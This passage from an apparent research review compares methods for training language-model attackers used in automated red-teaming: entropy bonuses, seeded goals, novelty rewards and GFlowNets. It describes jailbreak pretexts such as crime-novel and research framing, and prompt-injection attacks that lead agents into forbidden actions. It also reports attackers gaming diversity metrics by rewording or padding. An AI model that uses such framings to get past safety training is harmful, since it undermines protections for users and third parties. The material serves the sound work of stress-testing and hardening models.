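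$$\lambda=\frac{D-I}{D+I}$$

If the decreases total 3 and the increases total 1, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5, so the expected net change is zero. On the mathematics problems where the plain bonus had reduced coverage, the model trained with OPEFO solved 62.4% within 32 tries, compared with 59.8% for ordinary GRPO.

After training, each attacker wrote eight attacks for every goal in the AdvBench test set.

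| | No entropy control | Adaptive bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy (nats) | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate (%) | 83.9 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| Self-BLEU (higher = more alike) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance within a goal | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus reduced Self-BLEU by 29% but increased embedding distance by only 13%, which suggests it changed wording more than meaning. OPEFO made almost no difference to success or embedding distance. Each column comes from one training run, so the smaller differences could be chance. The table also omits the untrained attacker, so we can't tell from it how much diversity the three trained attackers had lost.

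The bonus was difficult to tune. With a maximum coefficient of 0.1, entropy stayed moderate. At 0.15 it exploded and the attacks became incoherent, even though the bonus was supposed to switch off above the cap. The adaptive formula may have contributed. With Bullwinkel and colleagues' settings, a drop in average reward from 0.6 to 0.2 raises the coefficient from about 0.045 to 0.115. An attacker that starts writing nonsense therefore earns less reward and, until its entropy reaches the cap, a larger bonus for randomness. Once every attack in a group fails equally, the reward provides no signal for returning to coherent attacks.

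Bullwinkel and colleagues then read samples of the attacks. Both the attacker with no entropy control and the one with OPEFO nearly always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The attacker with the entropy bonus also used documentaries, training courses and consultancy work as pretexts. The researchers judged this variety superficial because every version still placed the request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. They concluded that collapse happens at the level of strategy rather than tokens. They think the objective reinforces whatever framing works and does not encourage alternatives.

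That conclusion fits OPEFO's result well, but it may understate the bonus's effect. Tava's seven families of tactics separate fictional scenarios from harmless-looking backstories, so a request framed as training material would probably count as a different tactic from one framed as a crime novel. A defender that learned to refuse suspicious fiction might still comply with the training-material request. Whether the bonus produced new tactics depends on how finely tactics are divided, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not count how often each tactic appeared.

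Their explanation for OPEFO's weak effect is also incomplete. They note that $\lambda$ never went much beyond 0.12 in either direction, so there was little imbalance to correct. But Xu and colleagues report an average $\lambda$ of only about 0.001 in their mathematics runs, where OPEFO did prevent entropy from collapsing. More basically, token entropy may not have been low to begin with. The attacker without entropy control finished at 1.02 nats, while the OPEFO run started at 0.89. Bullwinkel and colleagues also show entropy falling steadily without control, which seems to conflict with those two numbers unless they measured them differently. If the numbers are comparable, the attacker settled on crime novels even though its token entropy was not low.

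### Why random wording need not bring new tactics

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let $X$ be the full text of an attack, $T$ its tactic and $S$ its seed. The text determines the tactic, so the variety of texts for one seed splits into two parts:

$$H(X\mid S)=H(T\mid S)+H(X\mid T,S)$$

The first part is variety of tactics, and the second is variety of wording within a tactic. The total also equals the sum of the expected token entropies over all positions, so for attacks of 100 tokens, the first and second attackers' averages of 1.02 and 1.60 nats would give totals of 102 and 160 nats. Choosing evenly among four tactics contributes only 1.39 nats. Even if the bonus had taken the attacker from one tactic to four, that would explain about 2% of the 58-nat increase, and wording would account for the rest.

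This also makes token entropy a poor way to detect lost diversity. If an attacker went from four equally common tactics to one but its wording stayed just as varied otherwise, its entropy would fall by about 0.014 nats per token, too little to notice on a training curve. Conversely, *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a model's token entropy can collapse while the variety of meanings in its output stays high, because most tokens are routine and become predictable as the model improves.

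Limiting the bonus to the first five tokens makes sense because the choice of tactic makes up a larger share of the entropy there. But a single tactic, such as a crime-novel framing, can open in many ways, and the bonus rewards them all equally.

Even if the bonus leads the attacker to try a new tactic, the reward works against keeping it. Suppose seven attacks in a group of eight use the familiar story and succeed, while the eighth has an unusual opening that leads to a tactic the attacker has never practised, and fails. GRPO then pushes hard against the new tactic. If the eighth attack also succeeds, GRPO reinforces the new tactic little or not at all, because the whole group has done equally well.

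Rewarding unusual strategies directly might also raise token entropy. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) gave models extra reward for unusual solution ideas in problem-solving tasks, and their token entropy stayed higher and steadier than with GRPO. An entropy bonus works in the opposite direction, rewarding token entropy, which is meant to lead to new ideas.

### Hard targets and easy targets

The two red-teaming results are compatible because the attackers had different problems. Against Meta-SecAlign, ordinary GRPO succeeded 5% of the time, so the attacker had not found a reliable attack. Against GPT-4.1, the attacker with no entropy control succeeded 84% of the time. It had found a reliable attack and kept repeating it. More randomness helps an attacker search, but against GPT-4.1 it mostly disrupted attacks that already worked.

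Yin and colleagues designed their bonus for searching. It weakens as success rises so that the attacker will concentrate on what works, which makes it weakest just when a winning tactic starts crowding out the others. Their results are good evidence that entropy control can keep an attacker from giving up too early, but they offer little evidence on whether it would still have several tactics at the end. Testing that would require sampling many attacks for each case from their trained attackers and sorting them by tactic, preferably after removing the instruction that prescribes one.

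Neither experiment compares a bonus with seeds directly. All of Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers had seeds, so their test shows only what entropy control adds to anchoring. The bonus acts on variety within a seed rather than across seeds. It doesn't reward the attacker for pursuing every goal, so an attacker with a bonus and no seeds could write many different requests for the same crime.

It is also unclear how much a defender would gain from the additional variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their defender with the one that Paulus and colleagues trained from the same base model. The two did about equally well on HarmBench, but Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender did worse on less familiar attacks. DAN prompts succeeded against it 22.9% of the time, averaged over three runs of the full method, and against the other defender 10.3% of the time. On WildJailbreak the figures were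 21.8% and 8.5%. Narrow attacks during training could explain the gap, but the two systems also differ in their training algorithms and much else.

### Assigning the tactic in the prompt

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training the attacker with several system prompts, a remedy closer to seeding, but they did not try it. Their attacker's system prompt describes a strategy, and part of the attacker's reward depends on following it. Training with only one such prompt may therefore encourage narrow attacks, whereas using several would encourage the attacker to keep several tactics in use.

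The reward might need to be stricter. The judge rates an attack's faithfulness to its goal ($f$), its compliance with the strategy ($s$) and its fluency ($h$), each from 0 to 10, and combines them as

$$P=\frac{f\,(s+h)}{200}$$

A faithful, fluent attack that does not use its strategy at all still scores 0.5 out of 1, and this score has only half the weight of the reward for harmful replies. An attacker could therefore use the same tactic under every prompt and lose only some of this score. Multiplying by $s$, as the formula already does with $f$, would make that loss much larger.

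The nearest test comes from mathematics and coding. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, a separate model writes several solution methods for each problem before training, and each method goes into the prompt for its own group of attempts. An added training term keeps any one method from improving much faster than the others. This raised accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over strong baselines, and training stayed stable where the baselines eventually collapsed.

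For an attacker, separate groups would protect weaker tactics from stronger ones, just as they protect hard goals from easy ones. The stronger tactic could still spread through shared weights, and the balancing term presumably helps counter this. But some tactics may never work against a given target, whereas several methods can reach the correct answer to a mathematics problem. A long list of assigned tactics could therefore use up much of the training budget on tactics that can't succeed.

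## What do novelty rewards add, and what do they cost?

A novelty reward gives the attacker credit for writing something unlike its earlier attacks, which encourages it to keep searching after one attack works. In most experiments these rewards raise diversity scores, often with little loss in attack success. Whether they lead to new tactics is much less clear, because attackers can raise the scores by rewording an attack or padding it with irrelevant text.

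### Paying for distance from past attacks

The usual version compares a new attack $x$ with a set $\mathcal{X}$ of earlier attacks, once by wording and once by meaning:

$$R(x)=r(x)-\lambda_B\,\mathrm{SelfBLEU}(x,\mathcal{X})-\lambda_C\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal{X}}\cos(e_x,e_{x'})$$

Here $r(x)$ is the judge's score, $e_x$ is the attack's embedding, and the weights $\lambda_B$ and $\lambda_C$ set the penalty for each kind of similarity.

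Suppose an attacker has been repeating one successful attack, so another copy has a similarity of 0.9 on both measures. A very different attack has similarities of 0.1 and 0.2, but it fails. If both weights are 1, the copy's reward is $1-0.9-0.9=-0.8$ and the failed attack's is $0-0.1-0.2=-0.3$, so training favours the failed attack. If both weights are 0.5, the rewards are 0.1 and −0.15, so training favours the copy. The two rewards are equal when both weights are two thirds.

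Favouring a novel failure can be useful, because an attacker has to try unfamiliar attacks before it can find new ones that work. A failure also stops being novel once the attacker repeats it. Favouring novelty is riskiest against a target that resists almost every attack, because novelty is then the easiest reward to earn and gibberish is very novel. Many systems therefore penalise gibberish.

With GRPO, novelty rewards mainly help by breaking ties. When all eight attacks in a group succeed, the success reward is the same for each and can't guide the attacker, but a novelty term favours the least familiar of the eight. A novelty term also breaks the tie when all eight fail, which can do harm. If four failures have a novelty score of 0.50 and four have 0.52, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the second four an advantage of +1, as much as successes get when half the group succeeds.

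### Curiosity-driven red-teaming

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, by Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT (2024), introduced novelty rewards to red-teaming. They compared each attack with every attack written since the start of training, set both novelty weights to 1.0, and added an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01. The attacker was GPT-2, with only 137 million parameters, and it had no list of harmful goals. Its inputs were the openings of film reviews or a few ordinary instructions, and a hate-speech classifier supplied the reward.

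In the first experiment, the attacker added a few words to a film review's opening to make another GPT-2 model continue it with something toxic. The curiosity attacker succeeded about as often as one trained with ordinary RL, and its attacks were much more varied in wording and meaning. It also succeeded more often against two models trained to follow instructions, including the 7-billion-parameter Dolly. Hong and colleagues think exploration helped there because effective attacks against these models were harder to find.

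They also tried simpler remedies. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the attacker's word choice more random, helped less than the novelty rewards. None of the KL penalty weights they tried gave both high success and high diversity. Another method rewarded the attacker for getting varied replies from the target, but the attacker learned to get them by asking nearly the same question over and over. When they tested the terms of their own reward separately, the entropy bonus slightly increased embedding diversity but had no effect on Self-BLEU, while the wording reward improved both.

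Their best-known result is less convincing. The attacker found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama-2-7b-chat, despite its extensive safety training. In a pilot study, sixteen people made 100 attempts and found none. If the attacker wrote 40,000 attacks, as in the other instruction-following experiments, its success rate was about 0.5%. At that rate, 100 human attempts would all fail about 60% of the time, so the pilot study is weak evidence that people are worse at this. The published examples also look mostly like classifier mistakes, and a novelty reward can push an attacker to look for many different ways to cause them. In one example, the attacker asked a harmless question about becoming a doctor, and the model oddly replied that a language model can't become one. The classifier rated that reply toxic with 94% confidence.

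Hong and colleagues measured diversity over all the attacks written during training. An attacker can score well on this measure by repeating one attack for a while and then moving on to another. A tester who keeps the whole log still gets that variety, but someone who uses the finished attacker may get much less.

Beutel and colleagues did test finished attackers. The curiosity attacker's output was more spread out than ordinary RL's, but less than that of their single-step seeded attacker. When they read its attacks, they found them "fairly uniform to the human eye". Its success was high on the first attack in each sequence and then dropped. The two experiments also use different models and inputs, but measuring the finished attacker could explain part of the contrast.

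### Treating success as a threshold

A fixed weight sets an exchange rate between success and novelty, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the right rate can depend on the model and the task. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, got rid of the exchange rate. Their attacker maximises novelty as long as its average harm score stays above a threshold $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[\text{novelty}(x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[r(x)]\ge d$$

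During training, the weight on success rises while the average score is below the threshold $d$ and falls while it is above. If $d$ is 0.7, an attacker that averages 0.75 gains no lasting benefit from reaching 0.95, so it can concentrate on variety. Zhao and colleagues argue that testers have little reason to prefer a reply that scores 0.96 to one that scores 0.83, especially since the classifier makes mistakes. Because the threshold applies to the average, some attacks can fail completely while the attacker explores.

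Zhao and colleagues also changed the novelty reward to compare each attack only with its sixteen nearest neighbours, instead of averaging its similarity to all past attacks. When the history is long, repeating an attack barely changes that average. Suppose there are 10,000 past attacks, and an unusual new one has a similarity of 0.10 to all of them. After the attacker has repeated it fifty times, the average similarity is still only 0.104, so repeating it again loses almost no novelty reward. With the sixteen-neighbour comparison, the similarity reaches 1.0 after sixteen copies, because all the neighbours are then identical to the new attack.

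To compare the methods fairly, they adjusted the curiosity attacker's weight on success until its success rate roughly matched theirs. Each row averages three runs.

| Attacker | Success (%) | Wording diversity | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 88.5 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity, weight 1.0 | 86.8 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 86.9 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
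| Curiosity, weight 0.4 | 69.2 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 68.6 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity, weight 0.3 | 44.4 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 48.5 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

Wording diversity is based on Self-BLEU, reversed so that higher scores mean more varied wording. The Vendi score, computed here from embeddings, estimates the effective number of distinct attacks in a set.

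Both kinds of novelty reward do far better than ordinary RL. The threshold attacker's clearest advantage over the curiosity attacker is its Vendi score, which is about 50% higher at every level of success. Its advantage in diversity of wording is large only when success is high, and the differences in mean embedding distance are only about as large as the variation between runs.

In the curiosity rows, success fell from 87% to 44% as the balance shifted towards novelty. The attacks' wording became more varied, but their meanings were no more spread out, with the mean embedding distance staying at 0.36.

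Zhao and colleagues' two changes, the nearest-neighbour reward and the adjustable weight, both seem to matter. At the lowest level of success, giving the curiosity attacker the nearest-neighbour reward raised its Vendi score from 0.083 to 0.102, and the full method reached 0.128. The adjustable weight also helped against two harder targets, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B. The curiosity attacker's success dropped sharply against them at its default weight, while the threshold attacker raised its weight on success and kept succeeding.

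To see whether defenders benefit, they also fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to refuse the successful attacks from each method and tested it on other red-teaming benchmarks. Training on the threshold attacker's output gave the most robust model, followed by the curiosity attacker's and then ordinary RL's. This is some of the most direct evidence that varied attacks make better training material, though results from a model that small may not hold for current ones.

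In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) reimplemented five methods with the same training code so that small programming differences wouldn't decide the result. They also found that DiveR-CT did better than the curiosity reward. No existing method scored above 0.5 on their combined measure of toxicity and diversity. They used GPT-2 as both attacker and target and limited attacks to ten tokens, which leaves hardly any room for tactics.

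Zheng and colleagues also warn against measuring diversity by the novelty reward logged during training. An attack can be novel when the attacker first writes it but have hundreds of near copies by the end. They therefore rescore every attack at the end against the full collection.

### When the defender changes too

Tan and colleagues use a penalty for repetition, and it applies only to successful attacks. They compare each success with a pool of earlier successes by Self-BLEU and by embedding similarity, and turn each similarity $s$ into a penalty:

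$$y(s)=e^{ks}-1,\qquad k=\ln\tfrac{11}{6}$$

An exact match reduces the reward by 0.83 on each measure, before weighting. A failed attack gets no reward for being different, which avoids one problem with the curiosity reward.

In the paper's ablation, the penalty increased diversity much less than training in a loop with a changing defender and judge did. The diversity score was almost zero with neither, 0.156 with the penalty alone and 0.514 with the loop alone. The penalty lowered the success rate by three to six percentage points against the weaker of the two test targets and raised it slightly against the stronger one, though the paper's text and table give different values for one of the figures behind those gains.

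A penalty only reduces the reward for a familiar attack, whereas a defender that learns to refuse the attack removes the reward entirely. An attacker that has found a reliable attack may therefore keep using it despite the penalty, as the attacker trained without the loop apparently did. But switching off the loop froze both the defender and the judge, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

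Token entropy collapsed during training in the attacker with neither the penalty nor the loop, stayed within a steady range in attackers with one of them, and was highest in the attacker with both. But the attacker with only the penalty scored just 0.156 on diversity even though its entropy stayed up, which is another reason not to use entropy as a substitute for reading the attacks. Tan and colleagues plotted steps 201 to 400 for attackers without the loop and steps 601 to 800 for those with it, so the loop kept entropy up for longer than is apparent from the graph.

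The diversity score averages the same two similarities that the penalty is based on, so some of the penalty's apparent benefit may be a higher score without more diverse attacks.

### How attackers game the distance

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that worry justified in an experiment. The attacker, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, learned prompt injection with GRPO and no KL penalty. Each seed was an action that an AI agent shouldn't take on a stranger's instructions, such as unlocking a door. A program checked whether the agent had taken exactly that action, so attacks that strayed from the seed earned no reward.

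Without a diversity reward, the attacker settled on one template that worked for nearly every goal. Wen and colleagues then trained new attackers with an extra reward for low similarity, as measured by a method such as BLEU, embeddings, or GPT-4o-mini as a judge. In this table, lower similarity means more variety.

| Diversity reward | BLEU | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to GPT-4o-mini | Success (%) |
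|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100 |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100 |
| Embeddings | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98 |
| BLEU and embeddings | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97 |

Every attacker did well on the measure it trained on, and attack success hardly fell. But the attacker trained on BLEU reduced its word overlap almost to zero while its embedding similarity rose. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores got a perfect score, but its embedding similarity was the same as that of an attacker with no diversity reward.

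Wen and colleagues then read the attacks. The attacker rewarded on BLEU changed capital letters and swapped words, while the one rewarded on embeddings put an irrelevant random question in front of the same injection. Each kept a single underlying strategy. GPT-4o-mini still scored the second attacker's attacks as almost completely different from one another, so checking one automatic measure against another is not enough to establish diversity.

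The success rates don't prove that attacks can be made more diverse without becoming less effective. These tricks reduce success only a little because they don't change the part of the attack that works. The target also seems to have been an undefended Llama model, because the bare instruction succeeded 31% of the time, the same rate Wen and colleagues report for that model. The padding might make attacks less effective against a stronger defence.

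Beutel and colleagues' length penalty would discourage the irrelevant questions, but not the capital letters. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that attacks can be far apart in embedding space without varying in style or type of risk, and proposes rewarding attackers for reaching different categories. Wen and colleagues also observed that attackers trained with different random seeds settled on different strategies. A simpler remedy would therefore be to train several attackers and pool their output, which would give some variety of tactics without any novelty reward but multiply the compute needed for training.

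### Novelty within a goal

The main advantage of novelty rewards over seeding is that they need no list of goals. The attacker can find attacks in areas that nobody thought to list, but only if the judge can detect that kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues' attacker found no attacks related to cybersecurity until they replaced its judge, a hate-speech classifier, with Llama Guard 2, which covers more kinds of harm.

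The drawback of novelty rewards is that the objective keeps changing. The same attack, with the same reply from the target, gets a lower reward as similar attacks accumulate in the history. A falling reward may mean that the attacker is getting worse, or only that it no longer produces unfamiliar attacks. With seeds and a fixed target, the objective stays the same throughout training.

Seed prompts and novelty rewards should in principle work well together, because seeds protect variety across goals and novelty rewards can protect variety within each goal. This depends on which past attacks the reward uses for comparison. Suppose there are 96 goals, with attacks 0.10 apart on the same goal and 0.50 apart on different goals. The attacker finds a new tactic for one goal, and the new attack is 0.30 from the earlier attacks on that goal. If its distance from attacks on other goals doesn't change,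 its average distance from the whole history rises by only $0.20/96$, or about 0.002. A reward that compares attacks only within the goal would rise by the full 0.20. Zhao and colleagues' nearest-neighbour reward should rise by nearly as much, since an attack's nearest neighbours will usually share its goal.

*Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of this kind. Its attacker writes a group of attacks on one goal, and a classifier checks whether each attack keeps to that goal. The training program ranks those that do by how much they differ from the rest of the group, and converts the ranks to scores between 0 and 1. An early stage of training rewards attacks only for keeping to the goal and for novelty. After that, a successful attack earns 1 plus its novelty score, and a failed attack earns nothing, however novel it is.

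A weakness of ranking is that it ignores how large the differences are. If all eight attacks succeed and are nearly identical, their rewards still range from 1 to 2, so the attacker could earn the top reward with a trivial rewording.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned an attacker on 2,000 examples built from existing jailbreak strategies, then trained it using RL with a novelty reward. They report a success rate of 62% against GPT-4o on HarmBench, with a diversity score of 0.987. An attacker trained with the same novelty reward but without the fine-tuning had a success rate of 53.5% and a diversity score of 0.863. Diversity was lower without the fine-tuning on all eight targets. Much of the variety may therefore come from tactics the attacker saw before RL, which would make sense because RL can only reinforce tactics that the attacker already tries occasionally.

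A varied attacker can also be much weaker than a repetitive one. When Wen and colleagues tested Guo and colleagues' attacker against GPT-4o on AdvBench goals, it succeeded on 9.6% of them with one attempt per goal and 47.1% with ten. Their own attacker, trained without a diversity reward, reached 99%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Guo and colleagues trained their attacker on deliberately weakened models, while Wen and colleagues seem to have trained theirs against GPT-4o itself.

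The other attempts to combine seeds with novelty rewards had mixed results. On unsafe content, Beutel and colleagues' style reward made attacks more varied in style, but the attacks also strayed further from their goals. Padmakumar and colleagues' diversity reward at NVIDIA worked in one configuration but made training fail in another. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, attacks were still very similar when the defender didn't change, even with seeds, a fidelity bonus and a repetition penalty.

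The most promising novelty reward compares successful, on-goal attacks only with others on the same goal, and also limits their length. It should at least avoid rewarding novel failures, drift and padding. We don't yet know whether it would produce new tactics, because most of these studies report similarity scores, which can be poor evidence of that, as Wen and colleagues' attackers show. Tava's setup would be a good way to test it. The seeded attackers there had no novelty reward and kept about 62% of their original spread within each goal. Researchers could add the reward, retrain the attackers, and have people count the tactics used on each goal.

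## What happens when attacks are sampled in proportion to their reward?

Training an attacker to sample attacks in proportion to their reward makes its output more varied than maximising reward does, often with little loss of success. But it doesn't reliably spread the attacks across many kinds of harm. Standard versions covered one to four categories of harm, and two newer versions covered six or seven. None of the red-teaming experiments with this method gave the attacker a seed for each attack, so they show what an attacker covers when it chooses its own goals.

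### Three attacks, two objectives

Suppose an attacker can write only three attacks, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. It would maximise its average reward by always writing the first. If it instead sampled in proportion to reward, it would write each attack with a probability equal to that attack's reward divided by the total, 1.8.

| Reward of the attack | Maximising reward | In proportion to reward | In proportion to reward to the tenth power |
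|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 50% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 44% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 6% | almost 0% |

Proportional sampling lowers the average reward from 0.9 to 0.81, and in return the tester sees two strong attacks instead of one.

The last column is there because real attackers can write far more useless prompts than useful ones. With a thousand prompts that each earn 0.1, the two strong attacks would make up only 1.7% of the output. Raising rewards to the tenth power makes the thousand weak prompts negligible even combined, but it also cuts the second attack's share from 44% to 24%. Higher powers bring the attacker closer to maximising reward, so someone still has to choose how much variety to give up for more successful attacks.

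### Generative flow networks

The method comes from drug discovery. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to propose batches of molecules for laboratory tests. The researchers' scoring model was only a rough guide to what would work, so they preferred many different high-scoring molecules to one top scorer. They called the method a generative flow network, or GFlowNet.

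The name refers to water flowing through pipes. A language model builds an attack token by token, so all possible attacks form a branching network of pipes. Water enters at the start, divides at each choice of token, and flows out at the finished attacks. The outflow at each attack should equal its reward. Suppose there are three possible attacks. Two, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, begin with the same word, and the third, with a reward of 0.8, begins with a different one. Of the 1.8 units that enter, 1.0 must take the first branch, and 90% of that must go on to the attack with a reward of 0.9. An attacker that picks tokens in these proportions writes that attack $\frac{1.0}{1.8}\times 0.9$, or 50%, of the time.

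Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible attacks, so the attacker has to learn the total along with the proportions. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed a loss that does this using only complete outputs. For text, it is

$$L(x)=\bigl(\log Z+\log \pi(x)-\log R(x)\bigr)^2$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the attacker writes attack $x$, $R(x)$ is its reward, and $Z$ is a learned estimate of the total. The loss is zero when $Z\,\pi(x)=R(x)$.

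Suppose $Z$ has reached 1.8, and the attacker writes the attack with reward 0.9 90% of the time and the one with reward 0.8 5% of the time. For the first attack, $Z\,\pi(x)$ is 1.62, which is more than its reward, so the update makes it less likely. For the second, $Z\,\pi(x)$ is 0.09, which is less than its reward, so the update makes it more likely. Ordinary RL would keep reinforcing the first attack because its reward is above average.

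A GFlowNet attacker and one trained by RL with a KL penalty can have the same target distribution. The ideal attacker under the penalty samples in proportion to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, and red-teaming GFlowNets have usually had a reward of the same form. In practice, the methods differ in their training data. The GFlowNet loss works on attacks from any source, including old ones stored in a *replay buffer*, while the usual RL algorithms learn mainly from the attacker's latest attempts.

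### From molecules to attacks

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, were the first to train an attacker this way. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 3,003 harmful prompts from AdvBench and another dataset as a warm-up. After that, the attacker wrote each prompt from scratch, with no assigned goal, and a general harm classifier judged the replies. The reward was

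$$R(x)=p(x)^{1/\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

where $p(x)$ is the classifier's probability that the reply is harmful, averaged on a logarithmic scale over five replies. They set $\beta$ to 0.1, which is the tenth power from the table, and $\gamma$ to 1.

Like a KL penalty, the second factor ties attacks to the starting model, sometimes very strongly. Two of the published prompts have nearly the same harm score, but their log-probabilities under the starting model are −26 and −88, so the ideal attacker would produce the first more than $10^{26}$ times as often as the second. But there are far more unusual prompts than ordinary ones, so as a group they can still make up a reasonable share of attacks, depending on how much total probability the starting model gives them.

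GFlowNet training worked well against weakly defended targets, but success dropped sharply against safety-tuned ones. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They went back to the warmed-up model and trained it to imitate the readable attacks that had scored above 0.7 for harm during GFlowNet training. The table shows results for attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, and then tested on ten other models.

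| Attacker | Success on its own target (%) | Success on the other models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 3.9 | 0.2 to 6.3 |
| Ordinary RL | 98.5 | 90.8 on one, 0 on nine |
| RL with a novelty reward | 0 | 0 |
| GFlowNet | 11.6 | 4.5 to 43.6 |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.2 | 22.9 to 77.2 |

Ordinary RL produced almost identical prompts, which were useless against nine of the ten other models. The two-stage attacker did much better, but the increase from 11.6% to 85.2% came from imitation, which gives every attack in the collection equal weight instead of sampling in proportion to reward. GFlowNet training seems to have helped mainly by finding attacks to imitate. When Lee and colleagues tried RL with a novelty reward as the first stage against Llama-2-7b-chat, it found none, while GFlowNet training found 9,021.

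Their diversity measure was the average embedding distance between attacks.

### When varied prompts share one category

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Active Attacks* that a GFlowNet's attacks could score well on embedding distance and still fall into one category of harm. They trained larger attackers (1.5 billion parameters) with a similar warm-up and again no assigned goals. Their judge, Llama Guard 2, sorts harmful content into eleven categories. The GFlowNet's published examples all fall under privacy, and nearly all are requests to find out where someone lives. The published examples from ordinary RL and RL with a novelty reward are all about breaking into or disrupting computer networks.

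Yun and colleagues' explanation is that once an attacker has found one rewarding area, it can easily find new wordings there and rarely gets any reward for exploring elsewhere. The objective may also contribute, because it assigns probability to individual texts and not to categories. If privacy has 1,000 successful wordings and another category has ten, all equally rewarded and equally likely under the starting model, a perfect sampler would draw 99% of its attacks from privacy.

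To solve this, they removed the easy rewards. Training ran for 5,000 steps, and after every 1,000 they fine-tuned the target to refuse the successful attacks found so far. They then reset the attacker to its starting model and emptied its replay buffer so that it wouldn't keep returning to old attacks. They saved the successful attacks from all rounds separately and trained a final attacker to imitate them.

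The three attacks from before show why this helps. If the target learns to refuse the first attack and its reward drops from 0.9 to 0.05, the third attack's share rises from 6% to 11%. If the second attack's reward then also drops to 0.05, the third attack's share reaches 50%, even though its own reward hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues' co-training also lowers the rewards of attacks as the target improves, but it doesn't periodically reset the attacker.

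The new attacker found attacks in six of the eleven categories. Diversity rose over the first five or so rounds, then levelled off. The retraining added 78 minutes to a run of 22 hours and 34 minutes, or about 6%.

Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned a target to refuse one method's attacks and then attacked it with the other's. The new method succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, while the GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target trained on the new method's. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Active Attacks* reports this as a gain of more than 400 times, but the ratio means little because 0.07% is less than one success in 1,024 attacks and the 31.28% has a standard deviation of 26 percentage points over three runs. The averages over four targets, 28% and 0.2%, are more reliable and still show a large gap.

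Wider coverage may not explain all of that advantage. In later rounds, the new attacker trained against targets that had already learned to refuse earlier attacks, so it may have learned prompts that still work after this particular kind of fine-tuning. It also succeeded less often against the original targets, averaging 89% compared with 97% for the ordinary GFlowNet.

The category count is also inflated. One of the six examples asks for the standard treatment for tetanus, which the judge classed as harmful specialised advice, and others ask whether some attitude is wrong. Yun and colleagues' diversity score, *categorical distance*, equals the share of pairs of attacks that fall in different categories, but it treats "not harmful" as a twelfth category. An attacker that wrote only privacy attacks would score 0, and could raise its score to 0.5 by making half of its prompts harmless.

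### Comparing attacks in pairs

Kwon and colleagues thought the ordinary GFlowNet collapsed partly because $Z$ is hard to estimate. If the estimate is far too low, $Z\,\pi(x)$ is less than the reward even for attacks that are already too common, so the loss makes every attack in the batch more likely. Common attacks appear in the most batches, so their probability rises the most, as in ordinary RL.

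Their *Stable-GFlowNet* removes $Z$ by comparing two attacks at a time:

$$L(x_1,x_2)=\left(\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2$$

Attacks with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 should appear in a ratio of 9 to 8, whatever the total reward across all attacks is. Kwon and colleagues prove that this pairwise loss has the same ideal solution as trajectory balance. Comparing every pair in a batch adds little computation because the language model still processes each attack only once.

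They made two further changes. One was to skip pairs with similar rewards, to avoid learning from noise in the judge's scores. At one of their settings, a pair counts only if one reward is at least 1.65 times the other. The attacks with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 would then not be compared directly, but comparing each with the attack with a reward of 0.1 would still determine all three probabilities.

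They also replaced the factor $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ in the reward with a fluency check based only on the least likely tokens in each attack. Gibberish gets almost no reward, while an unusual but readable attack keeps its full reward.

The attacker, the target and the warm-up data were much the same as in Yun and colleagues' experiments, and the attacker received one fixed instruction for every attack. Kwon and colleagues grouped the successful attacks among 1,024 by embedding similarity and counted the groups as distinct attacks. They tested the changes separately:

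| Loss | How the reward keeps attacks readable | Distinct attacks | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | Starting-model factor | 14 | not given |
| Trajectory balance | Fluency check | 67 | 85.8 |
| Batch average in place of $Z$ | Fluency check | 106 | 91.4 |
| Pairs | Fluency check | 108 | 82.9 |
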